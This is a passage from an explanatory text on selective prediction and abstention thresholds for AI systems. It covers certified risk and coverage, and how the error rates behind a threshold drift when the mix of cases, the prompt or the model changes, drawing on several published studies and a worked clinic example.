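| 10% | 84.61 (9.89) | 76.81 (7.55) | 79.34 (8.12) | 55.40 (3.20) | 57.97 (3.56) |
| 15% | 97.50 (14.95) | 90.21 (11.90) | 91.82 (12.56) | 60.52 (3.96) | 66.42 (5.15) |
| 20% | 99.96 (16.00) | 99.91 (15.98) | 99.91 (15.98) | 67.25 (5.38) | 77.52 (7.76) |
| Labels used | 2,738 | 2,738 | 6,572 | 3,834 | 6,572 |

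*All figures except the numbers of labels are in per cent, from Wang and colleagues.*

At the 20% target error, *LEC* answers 99.96% of the questions, the certified anchor 67.25% and SC-LEC 77.52%. A guarantee doesn't require giving up that much coverage here, because the model gets only about 16% of the questions wrong when it answers all of them, which is already below the target. *Learn then Test* certifies 99.91% coverage with the same number of labels as *LEC*.

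SC-LEC's coverage is low mainly because it picks the threshold with the largest reserve as its anchor, which favours a low error rate over high coverage. When Wang and colleagues instead chose the certified anchor with the highest coverage, SC-LEC answered 99.97% of the questions.

The 5% target gives a fairer idea of how much coverage is lost to certification. With 2,738 labels each, *LEC* answers 65.75% of the questions and *Learn then Test* 55.17%, a difference of about 11 points. In return, the developer gets a guarantee about the particular threshold they will use. *LEC*'s average risk of 4.98% is barely below the target, so some of its individual thresholds presumably had a risk above 5%. With 6,572 labels, the difference in coverage falls to about 7 points.

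*Learn then Test* had higher coverage than SC-LEC with the default anchor in 51 of the 60 settings, whether it used the smaller or the larger number of labels. In three, neither method answered anything. In the other six, both methods answered more than 99% of the questions, and SC-LEC was ahead by about a quarter of a percentage point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *Learn then Test* may be preferable for a fixed deployment and that their experiments show no practical advantage for SC-LEC over it for the same guarantee. For a company with one threshold to set, *Learn then Test* looks like the better choice on both coverage and the strength of the guarantee.

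The loss of coverage is much larger on TriviaQA, where the models make more errors. At a 10% target, Qwen2.5-32B answers 38.7% of the questions with *LEC*, at a risk of 10.2%, and 19.1% with *Learn then Test*. Using about 6,000 labels instead of 2,500 raises the certified coverage to 29.2% with the same model and confidence scores.

Certified coverage depends on both the system and how many labels the developer has, so a mediocre system with a large held-out set can score higher than a better one with a small set. Strict targets can also hide differences between systems. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, *Learn then Test* certifies no coverage for three of the four models and less than 0.5% for the fourth, even with the larger number of labels. With *LEC*, the same models answer between 2.6% and 14.5% of the questions, at risks of 5.2% to 7.3%. A company about to deploy one of these models should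 use the certified figure. A researcher choosing between them also needs the uncertified coverage and risk, along with $\delta$ and the number of labels behind the certificate.

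## What happens to the numbers when conditions change

Every figure so far, certified or not, describes cases from one source. But the clinic tests its system on last year's scans and uses it on next year's, perhaps after buying a new scanner, opening a second site or updating its software. Whether the old figures still apply depends on what changed.

Let $q(s)$ be the density of the confidence scores and $r(s)$ the chance that an answer with score $s$ is wrong. At a fixed threshold $\theta$,

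$$\text{coverage} = \int_\theta^\infty q(s)\,ds, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\int_\theta^\infty r(s)\,q(s)\,ds}{\int_\theta^\infty q(s)\,ds}.$$

Coverage depends only on how the scores are distributed. Risk also depends on what each score means. Three kinds of change can affect these numbers:

- The mix of cases changes. The clinic starts to see more patients with metal implants, for example. The system handles each kind of patient as it did before, but the difficult kind is now more common.
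- The scores move. The engineer who squared system A's scores left the answers and their order alone, but fewer answers passed the old threshold.
- The same score comes to mean a different chance of error. A new scanner might leave a smudge on its images that the network confidently reads as a tumour.

Real changes often combine these. If a score of 0.9 is less reliable for patients with implants, a larger share of these patients also makes a score of 0.9 less reliable on average.

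### When a fifth of the cases are new

Suppose the clinic's threshold lets the system answer 70% of familiar cases, with 5% of those answers wrong. On a new kind of case the system is more cautious and answers only 50%, but 30% of those answers are wrong. If a share $w$ of the workload is new,

$$\text{coverage} = 0.70(1-w) + 0.50w, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{0.035(1-w) + 0.15w}{0.70(1-w) + 0.50w}.$$

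| Share of new cases | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 70% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 68% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 66% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 30.0% |

When new cases rise from none to a fifth of the total, the clinic gets 660 answers a day instead of 700, a drop in coverage of four points. Wrong answers rise by two-thirds, from 35 a day to 58. The system declines new cases more often, but not nearly often enough to offset being wrong six times as often when it answers them.

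Coverage might not change. If the system also answered 70% of the new cases, the risk would be 10%.

### Which target can be restored without labels

The clinic that needs 70% coverage can restore it in an afternoon by recomputing the score quantile on recent, unlabelled scans.

The clinic meets its coverage target by lowering the threshold, but the answers this adds are the least confident ones. If 30% of the 40 additional answers a day are wrong, the clinic gets 12 more errors and its risk rises from 8.8% to 10%.

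The company with the error ceiling cannot tell from inputs and scores alone which threshold will meet it. Suppose two workloads have exactly the same inputs, and therefore the same scores, but 30% of the answers to new cases are wrong in one and 5% in the other. Any calculation that uses only the inputs and scores gives the same threshold for both. If the company keeps the old threshold, the risk is 8.8% in the first workload and 5% in the second. To tell them apart, it needs either labels for some recent cases or an assumption that rules out one of the workloads.

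### An 80% accuracy made of 92% and 58%

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues ran an early experiment on this problem with language models. They took a BERT model trained to answer questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other collections, which included trivia and questions about news articles. When it answered every question, the model was right on 81% of those from SQuAD, 40% to 48% of those from four of the other collections, and 18% of those from the fifth.

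With the softmax score, the model could answer 48.2% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy and 21.1% at 90% accuracy, averaged over the collections. These figures use thresholds chosen on the test set, so they show the coverage that was possible on the mixture, which may differ from the results of a threshold chosen on SQuAD.

At the 80% accuracy setting, the model was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 58% of the unfamiliar questions it answered. Someone who asked only unfamiliar questions would have seen an error rate of 42%, although the system's reported error rate was 20%.

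The softmax score fell on unfamiliar questions. The published shares imply that the model answered about 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the unfamiliar ones. But an answer with a score of 0.6 had about an 80% chance of being right on SQuAD and about a 45% chance on unfamiliar questions, so with a single threshold the model answered too many of the unfamiliar ones.

Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because any rescaling gives both kinds of 0.6 the same new value.

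Kamath and colleagues addressed this by training a second model, which they called a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right. It used the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and from a third collection that was not in the test.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
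|---|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD and a third collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |

Most of the improvement came from having a calibrator at all, and a smaller part came from showing it unfamiliar questions. Almost all of the benefit was on familiar questions. At 80% accuracy, the best calibrator answered about 76% of the familiar SQuAD questions, up from 59%, but it still answered about 36% of the unfamiliar ones, and 40% of those answers were wrong. Coverage rose by eight points, but the system was not noticeably safer for people who asked unfamiliar questions.

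The softmax score and the calibrator had nearly the same area under the curve on SQuAD alone and on unfamiliar questions alone, but the calibrator helped when the two were mixed. So a developer with a good risk-coverage curve for each source still doesn't know how the system will do on both together.

Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident answers to trivia questions that had been marked wrong, and found that 62 were valid alternatives or selected a slightly different span of text. The same confidence score can therefore seem to correspond to a higher error rate on new questions because their answer key accepts fewer valid answers.

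### Thresholds that met adversarial questions

Dancette and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary questions about photographs. They then kept the thresholds fixed and replaced a tenth of the test questions with AdVQA questions, which people had written to make existing models fail. The kind of photograph stayed the same. The table gives their results for OFA-Large, the most accurate model they tested.

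| Score and target risk | Ordinary questions: risk (coverage) | With 10% adversarial questions: risk (coverage) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Softmax, 1% | 1.01 (15.06) | 1.57 (13.90) |
| Softmax, 5% | 4.85 (53.11) | 6.50 (50.93) |
| Softmax, 10% | 9.83 (74.67) | 12.00 (73.16) |
| Selector, 1% | 0.99 (32.79) | 1.47 (30.17) |
| Selector, 5% | 4.99 (59.39) | 6.29 (56.31) |
| Selector, 10% | 10.05 (77.67) | 11.99 (75.66) |

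*All figures in per cent, from Dancette and colleagues.*

On ordinary questions, the thresholds gave almost exactly the target error rates. When adversarial questions replaced a tenth of the ordinary ones, every threshold missed its target, while coverage fell by only one to three points. The clinic example shows the same pattern. The figures imply that, with the selector and the 1% threshold, the model answered only about 7% of the adversarial questions but got roughly a quarter of those answers wrong. With the 10% threshold, it answered more than half of the adversarial questions and got about a third of those answers wrong.

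The two scores overshot the 1% target by similar amounts, but softmax would lose much more coverage if the risk on the mixture were brought back to 1%. Its coverage would fall from 13.90% to 1.30%, presumably because some adversarial questions were among the model's most confident mistakes. The selector's coverage would fall from 30.17% to 25.38%.

A larger share of adversarial questions can also change which system is better. With thresholds chosen on ordinary questions and a penalty of 100 per error, OFA-Large with the selector scores 18.78 in effective reliability on ordinary questions, and the less accurate CLIP-ViL scores 9.74. When a third of the questions are adversarial, OFA-Large falls to −12.91 and CLIP-ViL to 3.40. Of 17 combinations of model and score, only one with CLIP-ViL stayed above zero.

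AdVQA is a harsh test because its questions were chosen to mislead. But a comparison with VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, suggests that unfamiliar cases reduce coverage most when they look familiar. A smaller model, OFA-Base, was right on 59.6% of a mixture that was half AdVQA and only 48.1% of one that was half VizWiz. Yet with the selector it could answer 11.8% of the VizWiz mixture at 1% risk, compared with 4.0% of the AdVQA mixture. VizWiz differs from the training data in both its images and its questions, so the selector can more easily identify the questions that the model is likely to get wrong.

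Dancette and colleagues also tried showing the selector other unfamiliar questions during training, as Kamath and colleagues had done. It didn't help against AdVQA, as coverage at 1% risk went from 19.0% to 18.5% on the mixture with 10% adversarial questions. The added training questions may have been too different from AdVQA's, since Kamath and colleagues' calibrator gained most when the unfamiliar questions in training resembled those in the test.

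### Changing the prompt

The operator can change the system while the cases stay the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold to limit the error rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to 10% on multiple-choice science questions. They then kept the threshold and changed the wording of the prompt.

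| Prompt | Old threshold: risk | Old threshold: coverage | New threshold: risk | New threshold: coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal academic wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Asks for reasoning steps | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The formal wording made hardly any difference, but the request for reasoning steps raised the risk to twice the limit. If the test had about 586 questions, like the paper's other tests on this dataset, the system made about 80 errors in 395 answers, far more than chance would explain.

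Salem and colleagues explain that the reasoning prompt spreads the model's probability more thinly, so its confidence scores are lower even when it is right. That can account for the fall in coverage, but not for the risk failing to fall with it. If the scores had only dropped, the old threshold would have kept the most confident answers, and the risk would normally have fallen. With the reasoning prompt, the same score must also mean a higher chance of error.

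Setting a new threshold with labelled answers to the new prompt brought the risk down to 6.7%. The answers the system stopped giving had been wrong about 36% of the time, so it was right to drop them. But coverage fell to 36.0%, less than half the coverage with the original prompt at about the same risk. An operator with these numbers should go back to the original prompt.

A new version of a model can change both the scores and the errors, so there is little reason to expect an old threshold to suit it. Scores from different models don't share a scale. Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.5% of the science questions and Gemma-3-4B only 29.4% when thresholds were set separately for the same 10% limit. Their error rates without abstention were closer, at 17.6% and 22.3%. Salem and colleagues attribute the gap in coverage to Gemma spreading its probability over more options even when its answer is right.

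Some thresholds still work when conditions change. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, studied systems that write long answers and make doubtful claims vaguer instead of abstaining, for example by replacing an uncertain date of birth with the year. They measured risk as the share of claims that a fact-checking program couldn't support from Wikipedia, and coverage as the share of the original information that remained. They set thresholds on LongFact, a set of questions across 38 subjects, and applied them to FactScore, which asks for biographies. The results were worse than on LongFact, but Goren and colleagues describe the risk as "broadly aligned" with the targets, especially the stricter ones.

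This result is only partly reassuring, because it is an average over five models, and misses in opposite directions could cancel out. The models responded differently to the change of benchmark. When the system simply deleted doubtful claims, Qwen3-30B's area under the risk-coverage curve was three times as large on FactScore as on LongFact, while GPT-5.2's was slightly smaller. A company that uses one of these models needs to know how much that model's risk changed.

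### One threshold for several groups

An overall risk can be accurate even when few patients face a risk close to it. In the clinic example where a fifth of cases are new, the overall risk of 8.8% is within a 10% ceiling, but the risk is 5% for familiar patients and 30% for new ones. The clinic would meet its contract while new patients faced three times the ceiling.

Separate thresholds can prevent this. The overall risk is an average of the groups' risks, weighted by each group's share of the answers:

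$$R = \sum_j a_j R_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

If every $R_j$ is at or below the ceiling, $R$ is too, whatever the mix. The clinic could raise the threshold for new cases until at most 10% of its answers to them were wrong. Its overall error rate would then stay within the ceiling whether these cases made up a fifth of the workload or half.

Salem and colleagues tested this on their science questions. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard, set thresholds on equal numbers of each, and then applied those thresholds to a mix that was half hard and only 17% easy.

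| Model | Trials above 10% risk, shared threshold | Trials above 10% risk, separate thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Qwen's risk averaged 9.9% across the 500 trials, so close to the 10% limit that it exceeded the limit about half the time. The 47% is therefore less serious than it sounds. Even without a change in the mix, risk under the shared thresholds exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials.

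The grouping is also somewhat circular, because "hard" meant that the model itself had low confidence. A separate threshold for hard questions in effect requires low-confidence answers to meet the limit on their own, which would lower the risk under almost any conditions. To address this, Salem and colleagues repeated the test with a different model's confidence as the measure of difficulty. The shared threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds, so the advantage of separate thresholds doesn't depend on the circular definition.

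Salem and colleagues' full method adds a correction for testing several groups and falls back on a broader group's threshold when a narrower group's threshold rejects the case. When the mix stayed the same, the risk never exceeded the limit for Qwen or Llama, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. It is hard to accept their description of this loss as modest when Qwen's risk ended up at 1.8%, less than a fifth of the user's limit.

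Group thresholds work only if the system can identify each case's group when the case arrives, and if the scores and errors within each group stay as they were. A new scanner that changes them in every group would invalidate all the thresholds at once. Each group also needs its own labels. Certifying a 10% ceiling on a group's error rate with 95% confidence takes at least 29 labeled answers without an error, or 44 if the 5% chance of a wrong certification is split equally among five groups. The thresholds don't protect groups that nobody defined. Even when every group has the same ceiling, service is unequal because the system abstains more often on the harder groups.

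### Labelling new cases

The most dependable remedy is to label some recent cases and use them to set the threshold again. This works for all three kinds of change if the newly labelled cases are a random sample of the current workload and conditions then remain stable for a while.

Salem and colleagues measured how much coverage can be reached with a given number of labels. They moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each, to the science questions, which have four.

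| New labels | Old threshold | New labels only | Old and new labels pooled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 28.8% | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 28.7% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 28.7% | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 28.7% | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 70.4% | 41.7% |

*Coverage under a 10% ceiling, from Salem and colleagues.*

Conditions improved here, so the old threshold was too strict. With it, the system answered fewer than half the questions it could safely have answered, and Qwen and Gemma answered none. An operator who watched only the error rate would not have noticed the problem.

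With 25 new labels, the new threshold can't pass the test even if every answer is right. With 100, it reaches 55.9% coverage. Adding the old labels helps when there are 50 or fewer new ones, but with more than 50, the old labels mostly make the threshold stricter than it needs to be. Pooling is also riskier than it looks in this table, because the old labels would have made the threshold too loose if the new cases had been harder.

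The new labels have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random before setting Qwen's threshold, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Random mistakes are safe here because most answers are right, so a flipped label usually turns a right answer into an apparent error and makes the threshold stricter. A hurried reviewer who tends to agree with the system would instead mark wrong answers as right, which would make the threshold too loose.

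### Reweighting the old ones

If labels are too expensive, the developer can reuse the old ones and give more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. Rabanser and Papernot recommend this, or adapting the model to the new data, when conditions shift. With $v_i$ as the frequency of cases like $x_i$ in the new workload divided by their frequency in the old one, the estimated risk is

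$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i v_i\,g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 10% of the clinic's held-out cases were of the new kind, and such cases now make up 20% of those in use. Cases of the new kind get a weight of 2 and familiar ones a weight of $0.8/0.9 = 0.89$. The estimate then rises from 6.8% to the correct value of 8.8%. The only new information the clinic needs is how common each kind of case now is.

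The method assumes that a case of a given kind is as likely to go wrong as it used to be. This is reasonable when the patients change but doubtful when the scanner does. The old data must also include some cases of each kind. If the clinic's held-out set had contained no new cases, there would be none to give more weight to. With ten, half of the estimate might depend on one or two errors.

When Salem and colleagues moved to the science questions, reweighting raised coverage from 28.8% to 37.8% without new labels. Their table gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the additional answers kept the error within the limit. A hundred new labels would have raised coverage more, with less need to assume that the limit held.

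### Watching the coverage

Monitoring coverage takes no extra work, and a sudden change is a good reason to investigate. The reasoning prompt lowered coverage by almost 20 points, which any operator would notice within a day. In the clinic example, a drop of 40 answers a day is nearly three times the normal day-to-day variation of about 14, so a week of counts would make the change obvious.

However, the count doesn't show whether the risk went up or down, and it can stay the same when the risk changes. If the system answers new cases as readily as old ones, coverage can stay at 70% even if the risk doubles. An operator who treats steady coverage as evidence of steady risk is assuming that each score still corresponds to the same chance of error, which may no longer be true.

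Checking a random sample of answers closes this gap. If the clinic's radiologists re-read 20 of the system's answers every day, after ten days they should find about 10 errors at a risk of 5%, and about 18 at 8.8%. If the risk were still 5%, they would find 18 or more only about 1% of the time. Twenty scans a day is a lot for people who can read only 300, but they can also use the labels to set the next threshold. To do that, they should include some scans that fall just below the current threshold, since they can't tell from the answered scans alone how far they could safely lower it.
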